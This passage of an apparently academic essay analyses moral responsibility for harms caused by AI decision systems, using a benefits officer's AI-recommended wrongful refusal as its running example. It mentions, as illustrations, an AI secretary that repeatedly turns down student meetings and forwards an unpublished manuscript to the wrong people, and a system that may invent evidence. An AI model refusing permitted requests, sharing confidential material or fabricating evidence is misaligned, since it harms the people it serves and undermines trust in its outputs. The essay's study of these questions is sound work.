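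*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, instead traces responsibility to people's earlier choices. In one example, a driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She couldn't control the car during the seizure, but she is responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. Likewise, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can't predict which mistakes it will make, but he knows it might kill civilians. On this view, Ana's manager can't escape responsibility by saying that nobody could have predicted this particular refusal.

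The example works because driving with a known risk of seizures seems reckless. Healthy, careful drivers also know that they might hit a cyclist, and we don't blame them for accidents they couldn't reasonably have avoided. So the chapter is right that losing control doesn't always remove responsibility, but we also need to know whether the risk was reasonable to take. The chapter accepts that there may be a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

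Even then, according to the chapter, the gap may not be a problem. We hold people responsible partly to prevent the same thing from happening again, and a programmer may be able to fix the system without anyone being punished. We also do it to affirm the victim's dignity, but we can do that in other ways, such as giving a dead soldier a funeral. In 2022, Peter Königs similarly challenged people who worry about responsibility gaps to explain when these gaps occur and why they are bad.

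The point about prevention holds only if somebody has a reason to find the fault and fix it, and an agency has less reason to look when nobody has to answer for its refusals. The funeral is also a poor substitute for an answer, because it shows that the soldier mattered but not that anyone wronged him. Similarly, an agency could send the claimant a sympathetic letter and still deny making a mistake.

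In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. He has in mind choices in which moral considerations conflict and every option involves a serious moral loss. Such choices burden whoever makes them, and delegating them to another person only moves the burden. A sufficiently autonomous machine could make the choice without anyone bearing that burden. Suppose Ana's agency has one emergency payment left and two equally desperate families. It might be kinder to let software choose between them than to make an officer live with the choice.

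Unlike the case of the two families, Ana's actual file had a right answer, which someone might have found with a telephone call. But even in the families' case, somebody decided how many emergency payments there would be. If software makes the painful choice, the people who set the budget are less likely to hear from an officer who can't bear to make it again.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that some harms are blameless, and that for the rest we can indirectly blame people such as designers or regulators. They suggested that the problem may instead be a lack of control. If a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable, there is a "control gap" that someone has to close. This is a good way to think about a system before anyone uses it, but acceptable risks also harm people. If 50 wrong decisions in 1,000 were an acceptable rate, the agency would still have to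 say something to each of those 50 claimants.

According to *Responsibility gaps and technology*, much of this debate repeats older disputes about how important attitudes such as resentment are to responsibility. This helps explain why the two sides talk past each other. People who think responsibility is mainly about whom we may resent will see a gap whenever resentment has no proper target, while those who think it is mainly about giving reasons and repairing damage can often find a person to do both.

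### Owing something without being at fault

People can owe an explanation or a remedy even when they had too little control to deserve blame. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand (2023) imagine that you are talking to someone and suddenly slap her. She can fairly ask why, because she has good reason to think you controlled your hand. If you explain that you had a kind of seizure, you shouldn't be blamed, but she was still right to ask. And if you hurt her, it seems you ought to help her or call a doctor once you can. Some philosophers think only a blameworthy person owes a remedy, while others think causing the harm is sometimes enough.

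Van de Poel and Sand add that a person can take on responsibility for something she doesn't yet control, and try to gain control of it as a result. One of Ana's colleagues might decide to track down every refusal based on a gap, although she has no access to the logs when she starts. That would usually be admirable rather than required.

Maximilian Kiener proposed in 2022 that people can also take responsibility for a harm after it has happened, just by saying so. He compares this to consent, which changes what other people may do just because someone gives it. Taking responsibility makes a person answerable for what an AI system did, but it doesn't make her blameworthy. This is sensible, since a person can't become guilty just by saying that she takes responsibility.

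The obvious weakness is that everyone may decline, but the wrong person may also accept. If the manager asked for somebody to "take responsibility" for the refusal, Ana might feel that she had to, because her name is on it and she can't risk annoying the manager.

Lang and colleagues try to solve this by sharing the task out, in what they call shared responsibilization. They identify four gaps that opaque medical AI can create, and suggest who should take responsibility for each:

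| Gap | What someone has to do | Who should take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Work out when and for whom the system will fail, and prevent the harm | Developers and their companies |
| Explanatory | Tell the patient how the system reached its recommendation | Clinicians and hospitals |
| Retrospective | Answer for harm that has already happened and make amends | Clinicians and hospitals |
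| Corrective | Stop the same error from recurring | Developers and their companies |

They write a short speech for the radiologist. He tells the patient that he relied on technology that is rarely wrong, that he gave her a false sense of security, and that he is sorry to have failed in his duty to look after her health. The hospital might help with the costs, and the developer would use the error to improve the system.

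One could object that this is unfair to the radiologist, who arguably ought to have deferred to the AI and now has to apologise. Lang and colleagues reply that sharing the responsibilities makes each person's burden lighter, and that everyone involved chose to use a tool they knew would sometimes fail in ways nobody could explain. This reply works for a hospital that bought the system and for Ana's agency, but not for Ana, who never chose the software. We also can't copy the division of tasks exactly, because only the agency can correct a quota.

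Their account of refusing to take responsibility is also puzzling. They borrow Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation", in which someone has only two options, one heroic and the other wrong but blameless. They say it would be wrong for the radiologist not to take responsibility, but that nobody could blame him. Their reasons show that he is blameless for the misdiagnosis, but not that he would be blameless if he knew he ought to speak to the patient, could easily do so, and walked past her in the corridor instead. It seems simpler to say that talking to her is part of his job.

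### Strict moral answerability

Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, argue that answering for what an AI does is part of the job. In their example, the AI secretary that kept turning down meetings with students also forwards an unpublished manuscript to several people, each of whom seems to have a good reason to see it. The secretary handles dozens of messages an hour, so the head of the research group controls it mainly through her instructions.

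Suppose the manuscript reaches someone who shouldn't have it. She didn't foresee that message, and by delegating she gave up control over individual messages. If responsibility required such foresight and control, there would be a gap. Baum and colleagues avoid it with an argument from her duties:

1. Roles come with duties to guard other people against certain harms. A driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon against harm during operations.
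2. The instructions for the secretary set out what the head's roles require her to protect, such as confidential work and students' access to supervision.
3. When she runs an AI agent, guarding against these harms consists in writing the instructions, inspecting what the agent does and revising them.
4. So by doing this properly, she carries out the duties of her role.

They add the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what we must answer for depends on what we had a duty to guard against. The head must therefore answer for the leaked manuscript, because protecting it was her job. Her answerability is "strict" because it holds even if her instructions were excellent.

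David Shoemaker would object that a person is answerable only for what reflects her judgement. If nobody could have foreseen the leak, she had no chance to respond to the reasons against it, and she has nothing to reconsider. Kiener replies that she had an earlier chance to respond to those reasons by taking precautions against leaks, even though she couldn't stop that particular message.

This makes it reasonable to ask her, but she may only be able to answer that she took every sensible precaution. Most victims want more than that, but it is better than no answer, and the person asking can check whether it is true. Baum and colleagues think the student and the owner of the manuscript are entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct the agent's reasoning. The head can justify what happened, offer an excuse, show that the harm was outside her role, deny that the agent caused it, or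 acknowledge it and apologise. She becomes open to blame only if she can't justify or excuse it.

Their account also separates four kinds of failure, each of which would look different in Ana's office:

| What failed | Who answers for it | A possible example in Ana's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the instructions left out something important | Whoever set them | The manager wrote no rule about gaps |
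| Translation: the system couldn't take up the instructions properly | The provider | The software turned "find out why the records stop" into a search for the word "moved" |
| Compliance: the system didn't follow the instructions in use | The provider | It recommended a refusal on a file that it should have passed on without one |
| Inspection: nobody compared the results with the instructions | Whoever skipped it, or the provider if the logs were unreadable | The manager never looked at successful appeals |

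If none of these failed, the person in charge still has to answer for the harm, but nobody is to blame. The manager and the provider can also both be fully answerable for the same harm. Someone then has to decide whom the claimant should approach first, but that is a much easier problem than having nobody to approach.

The account has to be extended somewhat to fit Ana's agency. Baum and colleagues limit it to one person in charge of AI agents, and say it needs more work before it can cover institutions or several people sharing oversight. Ana's role gives her a duty to guard against wrong refusals too, but under the argument she is answerable only to the extent that she had a chance to take precautions.

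Another difficulty is moral luck, which is when our judgement of someone depends on things outside her control. Suppose two managers write identical rules, neither of which mentions gaps, and only one office gets a claimant who has moved house. That manager's rules may be judged worse, though they are the same as the other's. Baum and colleagues accept that their account only moves luck elsewhere, since it is partly luck whether instructions cover what later turns out to matter. They reply that having to answer for a bad outcome doesn't mean one was at fault. Only the unlucky manager has a harm to answer for, but whether she deserves blame depends on whether she should have thought of gaps.

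That is the right principle, but people find it hard to follow once they know the outcome. An investigator could ask managers from other agencies to assess the rules without telling them which file went wrong. If most of them also miss the omission, the manager has a good excuse.

The account could also encourage an illusion of control. A manager could keep detailed instructions and sign an inspection record every month while the software carried on as before. Baum and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't prevent this, but they think it makes the pretence easier to detect. They add that people remain answerable however much paperwork they produce. An investigator could check whether any inspection led to a change in the instructions, and whether the drafts changed afterwards. A year of monthly inspections with no revisions would be suspicious if claimants kept winning appeals.

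### Whether a person must bear the weight

So far the claimant's complaint has depended on the refusal being wrong. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that people can have a complaint about how a decision was made even if it was correct. Her examples include life imprisonment and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, the second of which is close to Ana's work. She thinks a human being has to bear the moral weight of such decisions. Someone must accept the judgement about this particular person as her own, knowing what it will mean for that person's life.

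Susienka's argument rests on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect we owe people simply because they are people. She thinks we show it partly by taking someone's situation seriously when we have power over them. In her view, an AI system can't do this because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share our vulnerability. The duty is stronger when the two already have a relationship, as a judge and a defendant do. She also thinks that people who hand such choices to AI damage their own dignity, because they lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society and of asking whether its rules are good.

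She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones. She acknowledges that a person who has repeatedly faced prejudice from other people might reasonably prefer an AI judge.

Ana's quick signature wouldn't satisfy Susienka, who doubts that having a human review the AI's output and sign the paperwork protects the people affected. When Ana only glances at a claim, she knows that refusals hurt people in general, but she hasn't considered what this one will do to this claimant, and she doesn't hold the judgement she signs. If Susienka is right, Ana also wrongs everyone whose claim she correctly refuses at a glance, and they will probably never win an appeal or learn that they had anything to complain about.

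The Ana who checked does better, but perhaps not well enough. Susienka says the person being judged deserves a judgement about her own case, not a report about people like her. Ana still relied on a generalisation about people who stop going to the doctor, even though a human made it. Forbidding such generalisations seems too strict, because every doctor reasons from other patients. But we can ask the decider to look for what is different about the person being judged, which here meant finding out why the records stopped.

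The Ana who argued for an hour probably bears the weight. She considered this claimant's case carefully, accepted the conclusion as her own and knew what the claimant stood to lose. The claimant got the respect Susienka describes, but the decision was still wrong, so bearing the weight is no substitute for getting the facts right.

Susienka's argument requires a person to take up the judgement, and the policy with the fewest errors already has Ana read every file. One could object that the claimant would rather have an accurate machine than a respectful human, but that objection applies to a right to a decision made entirely without AI, which Susienka's argument doesn't require. On the earlier figures, such a right would lead to 70 more errors in every 1,000 files than following the system.

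A harder problem is that benefits offices failed this standard long before they had AI. Officers signed summaries they hadn't read, and nobody can give full moral attention to 80 strangers a day. Susienka's claim therefore counts as much against the quota as against the software. It also gives the agency a reason to focus its officers' limited attention on refusals, since a claimant who has just been paid has much less need for someone to feel the weight of the decision.

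### What each party owes the claimant

When people ask who is responsible, they often confuse five things that we can now separate. In the table, we assume that Ana had five minutes for each file, except when she argued, that nobody had taught her that gaps can have innocent causes, and that the agency never tested the system on incomplete records.

| | Ana glances | Ana checks the records | Ana argues for an hour |
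|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Ana, for signing unread; the agency, for the reasons in the letter | Ana, for how she read the gap; the agency, for using an untested system | Ana, for why she gave up her doubts; the supplier, for what the system told her |
| Apology | The agency; Ana too if she had time to look | The agency; Ana for an honest mistake | The agency; Ana for an honest mistake |
| Compensation | The agency | The agency | The agency, which may have a claim against the supplier if the system invented evidence |
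| Changed procedure | The manager, who sets the quota | The agency, for training and telephone calls; the developer, for how the system treats gaps | The developer, for how the system answers objections; the agency, for a second opinion from someone who hasn't seen the draft |
| Blame | Mainly the manager; Ana if she had time to look | Whoever skipped the tests; Ana little or not at all | Whoever skipped the tests; Ana only if she signed while still in serious doubt |

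Compensation varies least because most of it doesn't depend on anyone's conduct. The claimant was entitled to her benefit all along, so the agency is holding her money and has to pay the missed months, whether Ana glanced or argued and even if everyone was careful. Losses that followed from the refusal, such as a late fee on her rent, are more open to dispute. If a remedy requires fault, she can recover them only from someone who was to blame. If causing the harm can be enough, the agency should pay for these too. Baum and colleagues leave this question open.

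Blame varies most from case to case, and there can be cases where no one deserves any. Suppose the agency had tested the system thoroughly, the supplier had given it honest error rates, and the claimant's file contained a combination of documents that nobody had seen before. Then perhaps nobody is to blame, but the agency still owes her an explanation, an apology and the money, and it must stop the system from making the same mistake with the next claimant.

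The person who has to change the procedure needn't be the one who deserves blame for it. If the manager who set the quota has retired, her successor is the one who can fix it. The successor did nothing wrong, but she will be at fault if she learns about the refusal and leaves the quota at 80.

An apology is the hardest obligation to transfer. The agency can pay on the supplier's behalf, and a new manager can correct an old one's mistake, but only Ana can apologise for not having looked. If she did look, she can truthfully say that she read the records, misunderstood the gap and is sorry for the harm to the claimant. She shouldn't say that it was all her fault, because that would be false and would protect the people who never tested the system. If the agency has its software draft the apology and gives Ana five minutes to sign it, the claimant will have good reason to doubt that anyone has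 yet read her file.
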